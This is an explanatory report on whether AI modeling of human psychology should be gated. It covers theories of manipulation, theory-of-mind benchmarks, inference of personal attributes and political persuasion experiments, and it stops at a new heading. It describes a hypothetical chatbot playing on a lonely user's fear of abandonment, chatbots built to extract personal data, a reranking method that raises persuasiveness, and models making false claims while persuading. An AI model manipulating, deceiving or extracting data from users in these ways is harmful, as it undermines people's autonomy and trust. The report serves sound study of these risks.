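# Strong modeling of human psychology as a dual-use capability: should access be gated?

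## What does it mean to call psychological modeling dual-use?

An AI system does psychological modeling when it infers a particular person's mental states, traits and likely reactions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some of this whenever they tailor a reply to the user. "Dual-use" is a term from arms control and science policy for knowledge or technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. People who call psychological modeling dual-use mean that the ability that lets a chatbot comfort or teach someone also lets it exploit them. If they are right, developers and governments have to choose whether to offer the ability to everyone or only to certain users in certain settings, as they already do with dangerous biology.

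Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot most nights. He has never said that he is lonely, but his messages get longer after midnight, he apologizes for taking up its time, and twice this week he has asked whether it will still be there tomorrow. The chatbot infers that he is lonely at night and fears abandonment. It can suggest that he call a friend he has mentioned. Or it can tell him that people tend to drift away but it never will, and ask him to stay a little longer. Both replies depend on the inference, because without it the chatbot would have no reason to bring up the friend or to play on his fear.

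The inference half of this case has a real precedent. In 2017 an Australian newspaper exposed internal Facebook documents in which the company described an ability to detect from posts, pictures and activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at teenagers, but it did not deny that it could. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) take the documents as a warning in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*.

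Researchers who build such abilities admit the same about their own work. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that recognizes what a person wants, infers what they believe, and adapts its strategy. Its ethics statement acknowledges that the same reasoning could be used for deceptive marketing and recommends strict safeguards in areas such as finance and politics. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can forecast where a conversation is heading from the speakers' mental states, using transcripts of counseling, emotional support and persuasion. It warns that accurate forecasts could help someone exploit vulnerable groups. It also warns that weak modeling can cause harm, because a model that misjudges a distressed person's state could give advice that makes things worse.

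### Knowing what someone feels and caring about it

Psychological modeling includes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and use them to predict behavior. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, which asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. In the opening case, theory of mind covers the guess that the man hopes for a reassuring answer right now. Psychological modeling also covers guesses about his lasting traits, such as a fear of abandonment.

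A system can model human psychology without feeling anything. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is representing another person's state accurately, from affective empathy, which is responding with a corresponding feeling. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites Blair's 2005 review of people with psychopathic traits, who respond weakly to others' distress yet can still represent what others think and feel. In humans, at least, cognitive empathy can therefore remain when affective empathy is weak. The paper notes that the comparison with AI is limited, because a psychopath has blunted emotional machinery and a language model has none. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large models outscored humans on cognitive empathy tests but scored below them on affective ones.

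The danger lies in how a system uses its understanding of people, not in its lack of feeling. A person who shares your sadness may still use it against you, while a system that feels nothing could reliably send the lonely man to his friend. *Heartificial Intelligence* even counts the lack of feeling as an advantage, since such a system can give support without emotional fatigue. *Computer says "No"* (2022) locates the ethical problem in what a chatbot does with empathy, because knowing what pleases people also means knowing what hurts them. For an AI system, then, "caring" is best understood as choosing replies according to the man's interests rather than something else, such as how long he stays in the app.

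### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The most widely useful definitions for AI come from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through irresistible incentives, and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

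The suggestion to call a friend counts as rational persuasion if the chatbot gives a reason the man can check, such as that he said he felt better after he and the friend last talked. The appeal to his fear is manipulative for two reasons. It exaggerates a danger to someone already inclined to believe in it, and it makes a promise ("it never will") that no company can keep about its product.

El-Sayed and colleagues find "little inherent process harm" in personalization, which means fitting a message to facts known or inferred about its recipient. They treat it as part of reasoning with someone. A person with a history of burnout should hear the arguments for taking a break, and arguments in a language the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion. Persuading people fairly therefore requires some psychological modeling. But they also warn that an anxious person is easier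 to manipulate by fearmongering, and that personalization makes manipulative tactics more effective. They rank personalization as the least risky of six mechanisms of persuasion, with deception and manipulative strategies as the riskiest. That ranking fits a mechanism considered alone, but in the opening case the system uses its modeling of the person to choose which fear to use.

The "process harm" in that phrase is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning from the way the influence works, while outcome harm is any bad result that follows. If the man stays for ten more minutes and then sleeps well, he has suffered process harm and perhaps nothing else. If he instead calls his friend for good reasons and the friend is cruel to him, he has suffered outcome harm without process harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) base their experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*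 on this division. They count manipulative tactics in transcripts and separately measure changes in what participants believe and do.

Popular explanations tend to combine the two. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post introducing that research, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. But a chatbot could also use the man's fear to get him to phone, by telling him, "Call her tonight, or she will forget you too." Calling may well be good for him, so King's wording would not cover this reply. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would, which seems right, since the chatbot could have given him an honest reason. Mixtures like this are common. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites health research and shames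 the client's body in the same session.

### Three accounts of what makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, opens with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation. One is to focus someone's attention on something they fear and heighten the fear until they change their mind, which is almost exactly what the chatbot does. Philosophers disagree about why such a tactic counts as manipulation, and the disagreement matters in practice because a developer or regulator would look for different things depending on the answer.

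One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and little else. The lonely man reads the chatbot's line, thinks about it, and decides to stay, so the line hasn't bypassed his deliberation. We could broaden the definition to cover any non-rational influence, but then it would include graphic warnings about smoking, as the encyclopedia points out, and also the warmth with which a good chatbot suggests calling a friend. Some emotional appeals may be rational, but saying so doesn't settle which ones are, which was the original question.

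Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by targeting their vulnerabilities, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the opening case well if the man doesn't know that his chatbot's maker profits from long sessions. It fits less well if the app tells him, say with a banner that reads "this companion may use your emotional profile to extend conversations", and the line about people drifting away still works on him.

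In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk collects cases in which people recognize the manipulation and are still affected by it. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels even though she can see what he is doing. A marketing expert recognizes the baby-product advertisements targeting her as her thirtieth birthday approaches, yet starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also gives an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If influence must stay hidden to be manipulation, then a victim who sees through it is no longer being manipulated. Responsibility shifts from the manipulator to the target, and the obvious policy becomes educating the public. Susser and colleagues anticipate part of this. They suspect that overt guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hiding, and argue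 that an influence we know about becomes one more thing we can take into account. That is plausible for many advertisements, but less plausible for influence that plays on a fear of abandonment late at night, because the fear does not go away when someone names it.

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator uses some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness", but in his later essay *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested lazy people and many manipulators are painstaking schemers.

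The indifference account fits the opening case best. If a company trains a chatbot to lengthen sessions, the chatbot produces the line about people drifting away because it keeps users typing, regardless of whether it helps the man see a reason to stay. On this account, the line is manipulative even with disclosure and even though he deliberated. Awkwardly, the account also implies that if a chatbot suggests calling a friend only because users rate such replies highly, that reply may be manipulative too, even if an innocent reply would use the same words. Klenk accepts that the category is broad, including much of what parents do with small children, and treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question. Indifference is therefore a poor test for a ban, but it is a good reason to examine what a system was trained to pursue, which a transcript alone will not show.

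Some argue that software cannot manipulate because it has no aims. But the encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones raise engagement, and it could settle on influences we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could respond that manipulation needs no intent, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the designers are at fault for not taking enough care. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effects. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition, which suits their experiments because they gave the model a covert goal. Ordinary products don't come with a known goal of this kind, so a workable definition for them is influence that deceives people or exploits their emotional or cognitive weaknesses, instead of offering reasons they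 can weigh.

### What theory of mind adds on each side

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the fullest account of both the benefits and the risks. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and Street starts from the premise that people explain their own goals badly. Someone who types "help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson, and a model will serve them better if it infers which one. It can also fit an explanation to what the listener already knows and respond to distress in elderly care or psychological support. In a group, it might identify which co-author needs a gentler comment. Street also sees a use in moral judgment, including for safety. A model that infers a malicious purpose behind a question about chemical compounds can decline to answer, and removing its ability to make such inferences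 would remove that protection.

The risks come from the same abilities. Deceiving someone depends on predicting what they will believe. A model that predicts how a reply will make someone feel can favor the pleasing answer over the one that serves the person's long-term goals, for example by leaving a voter's biases unchallenged. Empathetic replies encourage people to disclose more than they should. Street also cites research on children, which found that "ringleader" bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that could reason through more layers of "I think that you think" beat agents that could reason through fewer, with gains up to the fifth layer.

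Street argues that both inaccurate and accurate inferences can cause harm. A model that infers wrongly might mistake a user's complaint about their boss for a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter. Accurate inferences help with all the listed benefits but also increase the risk that a model will manipulate, deceive or out-negotiate its user. Much of this argument relies on an analogy with human psychology, and Street asks for experiments to test whether models adjust their replies to users' inferred states at all. The analogy does support the limited claim that skill at inferring mental states does not guarantee good intentions.

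One of Street's risks, which this report calls emotional capture, is attachment or dependence strong enough to give a system, or whoever runs it, leverage over a person's choices. It can develop without any manipulative messages. If the chatbot is patient and perceptive every night for a year, the man may come to need it even though it always tells him to call his friend. Street suggests that this happens partly because you can't believe a chatbot knows you are sad without already believing it has a mind. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe a feedback loop in which outputs that resemble mind-reading lead users to see a mind in the system, which strengthens their belief that it reads theirs. Users may then rely too much on its advice and emotional support.

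The remedy under debate is gated access, which means offering a capability only to approved users, for approved purposes or under stated conditions. A clinic might get a chatbot that models its patients closely, while a companion app gets one that models its users less closely. Gating carries its own risk, because people without a socially skilled assistant could be at a disadvantage to people who have one, as Street's paper warns. Whether gating is worth that risk depends on whether a chatbot can be capable of inference without capture and, if not, on who should have access to it.

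## How well do language models infer what people think, feel and intend?

The chatbot in the opening case inferred that the man was lonely and feared being abandoned, though he had told it neither. Researchers usually test this ability with a much simpler task, the false-belief test, which psychologists devised for children in the 1980s. They give a model a short story in which a character is mistaken about something, and ask what the character will say or do. Language models now do well on many of these tests, though researchers disagree about what that proves. Inferring things about real people is a separate skill, and models' results on it look different.

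### A false-belief test, step by step

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested eleven models on 40 such tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two separate sentences, one in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and another in which she calls a friend to say what she has just found a bag full of. The correct answers are popcorn for the first and chocolate for the second. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 completed each sentence correctly in all 1,000 repetitions.

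A model could give the same answers by repeating whatever the label says, or by completing every story as if the character were wrong. Kosinski therefore wrote three variants in which Sam ends up with a true belief, because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn. He also wrote a version of each of the four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, making eight stories with two sentences to complete in each. A model gets credit for a task only if it completes all sixteen sentences correctly. A model that picked one of the two words at random would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

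ChatGPT-4 was least consistent when Sam had looked inside the bag. In 88.5% of repetitions, it completed the story with Sam telling her friend about popcorn. In the rest, she told her friend about chocolate, even though she had just seen there was none. Kosinski also gave the model the story one sentence at a time. Before the first sentence, it usually predicted that Sam would find money or gems. After that sentence, which mentioned popcorn, it switched almost entirely to popcorn, so its answers depended on the story and not on a fixed preference for what bags contain.

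Under these rules ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in past studies. Two slightly older models solved 20%, and the smaller and oldest ones solved none. A correct set of answers shows that a model's predictions distinguish what is in the bag from what Sam thinks is in it, at least in a short story that states everything relevant, but not how the model does this. Kosinski argues that machines that behave as if they had theory of mind would matter even to people who deny that the machines have it. That is certainly true of manipulation, because software used to deceive someone only has to predict that person correctly.

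### What happened when the stories changed

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) made Kosinski's original, stronger claim that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks. That test lacked the true-belief variants. After Kosinski added them and revised the stories, a newer version of GPT-3 solved only 20%, so much of the early success had depended on a lenient test.

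Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, challenged the original claim by changing details that should change the answer. In one story, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled as chocolate. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still put the probability that Sam believed it held chocolate at 95%. The probability was 98% when the story stated that Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket at 99%, although Mark had moved it himself. The model seemed to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

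Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 times 261, we should suspect that it memorized the easy ones, rather than credit it with 99% of multiplication. He also rejects the choice Kosinski posed between granting these models theory of mind and giving up the tests we use on children. Ullman replies that when we judge whether someone understands other minds, we may consider how they are likely to be producing their answers. A test that is good evidence about a child can therefore be poor evidence about a machine that has read thousands of similar stories.

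Shapira and colleagues (2023) raised a similar suspicion in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, and also found that slight alterations could change models' performance. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unconscious cues.

ChatGPT-4 overcame some of these failures. It handled two of Kosinski's later variants that closely resemble Ullman's, in which Sam looks inside the bag or hears the truth from her cousin. Ullman had expected something like this, and compared testing any one system to filling a basin full of holes. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues ran a wider set of psychological tests on humans, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, as PsyPost reported. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched humans on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. But the review also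 notes that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the published test items during training. This would seriously weaken any comparison with people, who rarely see the items in advance.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out what models got wrong in the altered stories. They conclude that models often missed an ordinary inference about the physical world, that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. This partly supports the claim that the models have a theory of mind, because they may have tracked Sam's beliefs well enough once the story stated what she could see. But real conversations don't spell out such things, so the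 result is less reassuring for anyone relying on the models.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement about models' theory of mind to researchers asking different questions without saying so. Some ask whether models match human behavior, and others ask whether they match the computations behind it. For gating, behavior matters more, because accurate predictions can help or harm someone however a model arrives at them. The computations still matter for guessing where the predictions will fail.

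### Longer reasoning and emotional understanding

Many recent systems are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. This training has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it also helps models infer what people think and feel. The study tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. HiToM contains stories with deceptive characters and beliefs about beliefs, up to four layers deep. ToMATO asks about the mental states of characters in a conversation. ToMBench covers emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs.

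The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Gong and colleagues found for four pairs of models, with the non-reasoning model's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's score after it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o → o3 | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 60.7 → 74.7 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 55.8 → 48.1 | 58.6 → 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 82.2 → 81.7 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 73.2 → 71.4 |
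| ToMBench | 79.7 → 81.8 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 67.4 → 72.9 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning raised scores for every pair on ToMBench and lowered them for every pair on ToMATO, though some of the differences are tiny. More reasoning could also lower scores on HiToM, where OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning tends to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one, because social questions offer few intermediate steps that a model can check.

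A limit on answer length may explain part of this. The researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever they could set a cap. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of them may have hit the cap before the model finished. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is consistent with either explanation.

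HiToM is a multiple-choice test with a long list of options. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often worked backward from the options, trying to justify each one. When the researchers removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, apparently because it had relied on the options. Multiple-choice scores can therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

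Another difficulty is that the right answer to a question about emotion or intention is often debatable. In one ToMBench item, two children are watching others on a playground, and the test asks why one smiles at the other. The options include that she remembered a joke and that she is suggesting they make new friends. When a model had to reason before seeing the options, it guessed that the smile might signal an agreement to go to the park, which was reasonable but not among the options. Even so, o3's 81.8% on ToMBench is consistent with the finding in *Heartificial Intelligence* that large models outscored humans on cognitive empathy tests. Models from 2025 could usually pick the answer that test writers considered the best account of a described feeling or motive. Neither kind of test lets a model ask questions to correct a misreading, as a friend could.

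### Deciding whose mind matters

In all of these tests, unlike in real conversations, the question tells the model whose mind to think about. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that using theory of mind takes two steps. You first decide whether you need to model another mind at all, and how deeply. For example, you may need to consider only what the other person believes, or also what they believe that you believe. Then you work out what those beliefs are. Wagner and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks make the first decision for the model and test only the second step, which is closer to a logic puzzle.

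When the lonely man asks whether the chatbot will be there tomorrow, it could be a practical question about whether the app will be down for maintenance. Nobody prompts the chatbot to consider what he fears, so it has to notice that his state of mind matters. A chatbot can also read too much into a remark. Wagner and colleagues point out that someone who reasons too shallowly can miss another person's malicious intent, while someone who reasons too deeply in a cooperative setting can come to see threats that aren't there. A companion chatbot that took every "good night" as a sign of abandonment would make the second mistake.

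To support their case, Wagner and colleagues took questions from HiToM and from FANToM, a benchmark based on conversations, and asked models only how many layers of belief each question required. GPT-3.5 struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. The researchers infer that the benchmarks make the required depth obvious, so the remaining errors come from reasoning through the layers. The result could also count in the models' favor, since it shows that GPT-4o can identify the right depth when asked, but it doesn't test the disputed ability, which is to do so unprompted, as ordinary use requires.

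Wagner and colleagues therefore call for interactive tests, in which the model takes part and has to adapt as it learns about the other side. Some of these tests require the model to change another player's mind, as in the persuasion game of *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). Others are strategy games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models play two such games. "Mentalization" here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to guide your own choices.

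In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice if the employer does not inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so a good player had to consider how each choice would affect the program's next one. Humans earned an average payoff of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.533. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371. DeepSeek's chat model did slightly worse, because it shirked in almost every round no matter how often it was caught.

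Sohail and colleagues then asked the weaker models to predict the employer's move before each choice. GPT-4.1 rose to 0.556, level with the humans, and its choices changed from those a simple reward-learner would make to ones that anticipated the opponent's reactions. This is good evidence for the distinction Wagner and colleagues draw. GPT-4.1 could model its opponent but did so only when prompted, whereas GPT-5 did so unprompted. Safety testers would say that GPT-4.1 had the capability (what a model can do when it tries) but not much propensity (how often it does so unasked).

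Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned far more once it had to make predictions, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Across all the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Some of the gain may therefore have come from switching more often, not from understanding the opponent better.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against programs at each of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level. Humans did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because people had three seconds to choose, while the model received the history of play in writing with no such deadline. The programs also followed fixed rules, which a player good at finding patterns could exploit without thinking of the programs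 as having minds. The researchers' estimate of a player's skill at adjusting to the opponent's level was only weakly related to the player's score, and the relation was not statistically significant.

These games partly answer the objection, because they show that a 2025 model can track an adaptive opponent without being cued to. But a player still knows from the rules that there is an opponent and what that opponent wants, and a conversation with a friend, a customer or a patient has no such rules.

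### Inferring the truth about real people

Real people also lie, and someone trying to tell lies from truths usually does little better than chance. This is harder than working out what Sam believes in a false-belief story, because the story provides the facts that Sam's beliefs follow from, while a liar tries to sound truthful. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why people detect lies so poorly. Most cues are only weakly related to lying, and people pay too much attention to body language, which is among the least informative cues.

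The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues in which 3,653 automated models built to detect lies averaged 74.4% accuracy, higher than human judges. There is less evidence on general-purpose language models. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes tests in which they were more accurate when the prompt included labeled examples of lies and truths, but it notes that there are still far fewer studies of AI lie detection than of humans.

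An accuracy of 74% would still be too low for many uses, but it could be enough for some harmful ones. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie, and the model is equally accurate on lies and truths. Out of 1,000 statements, it would catch 74 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 234 of the 900 truths, so about three quarters of its accusations would be false. An insurer or therapist who acted on them would wrong many honest people. A scammer sorting through thousands of potential victims would mind the errors much less, because a wrong guess only wastes a message.

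People also reveal a lot without meaning to. Someone who complains online about a particular tram line and mentions a school reunion has given clues to their city and age. By 2023, leading language models could infer eight personal attributes from real people's posts. Their first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the right answer was among their top three guesses about 95% of the time. Such inferences can help identify anonymous posters, because location, gender and date of birth are together enough to single out about half of the US population. Anyone who links a name to an anonymous account can also link that name to whatever the account reveals, such as details of the person's mental health.

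Stanford AIMS Lab's *SynthPAI* page describes a benchmark that tests how well models infer personal attributes from online comments, without exposing real people. It contains 7,823 comments by 294 invented authors. Eighteen models give ranked guesses for up to eight attributes of each author: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The guesses are graded against answers that humans have checked. The lab lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that models still have room to improve. Invented authors may leave clearer or fewer clues than real ones do, so the scores may not reliably predict how well models do on real people.

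All eight attributes are facts that a person could enter on a form. Inferences about personality are harder to test. No record shows whether the lonely man fears abandonment, so a researcher would have to compare the model's guess with his answers to a questionnaire. People don't always describe themselves accurately, so if the two disagreed, the model might still be right. High accuracy on age or occupation therefore doesn't show that a model can accurately infer the traits a manipulator would most want to know.

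A chatbot can get people to tell it things it would otherwise have to infer. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which users revealed up to 12.5 times more personal data to chatbots that researchers had deliberately designed to extract it. Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) covers research at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It describes deception games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep information secret if they believed their partner was an AI. Gausen called the systems superhuman at extracting that information.

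## How persuasive are language models?

In a conversation of about ten minutes, a language model can shift a stranger's opinion on a political issue more than a campaign advertisement or a champion debater can. Almost all the evidence comes from online experiments with paid participants. Researchers mostly agree on what happened in those experiments, but not on how large the effect would be among people who aren't paid to listen.

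### Measuring a change of mind

Most of these experiments ask participants how strongly they agree with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then chats with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and answers the same question again. Some people answer differently the second time for no particular reason, so researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, who either skip the conversation or chat about something unrelated. If the group the model tried to persuade ends up at 58 on average and the control group at 49, the conversation had an average effect of nine points.

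An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides, so some researchers also ask participants whether they now support the policy, or how they would vote. These measures don't show how the model persuaded people, since sound reasons and clever lies could both produce a nine-point shift. To find out which the model used, researchers have to examine the transcripts, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

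### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Conversations moved people by about nine points on average. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

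The researchers estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive, a smaller gain than many people expected. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, can add more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size and differed only in their post-training. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

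OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Another method worked better:

1. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the person.
2. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies.
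3. The second model picked the reply with the highest predicted effect, and the participant saw only that one.

Using a second model to choose the most persuasive draft reply added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two of Meta's Llama models achieved without it. Both Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Predicting which reply will move someone is a kind of psychological modeling, though the second model had learned mainly what moves people in general.

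The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that drew more on psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on asking people about their experiences and listening to the answers.

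Personalization helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. They trained others on data that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no version added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The gain is small for the technique many people feared most, although nine facts and a short explanation tell a model little about a person.

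The number of factual claims mattered far more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

The models that made the most claims also tended to make more false ones. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those conditions, nearly 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

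The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and resorts to weaker material. The errors matter even if they are a by-product, because misrepresenting information can make an output manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. A developer who trains a model only to persuade could therefore end up with a more deceptive one.

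### Persuading voters

People might be harder to persuade about a choice between presidential candidates than about policy, where opinions are often loosely held. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during real election campaigns. They assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

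After three exchanges, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters less, by 1.51 points according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. These shifts are small, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

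The effects were larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, where chatbots moved opposition voters by up to ten points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that when the researchers asked participants in those countries how they would vote that day, roughly one in ten had switched. Chatbot conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics also had effects of more than ten points. One plausible explanation is that most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, but Massachusetts voters had heard much less about psychedelics.

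The size of the effect on votes depends on the comparison. In Canada, people whose chatbot argued for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot argued for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues also compared participants with their own earlier answers. By that measure, the chatbots for Carney raised his support by 5.0 points, and those in the United States raised support for Harris by 2.1 points and for Trump by 1.4. A campaign with the only good chatbot could expect something like these smaller gains, if it could get voters to talk to it.

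Here too, facts seem to account for much of the persuasion, though not for every candidate. Chatbots for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told them to avoid facts and evidence. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the same restriction made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to the facts.

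### Differences between companies' models

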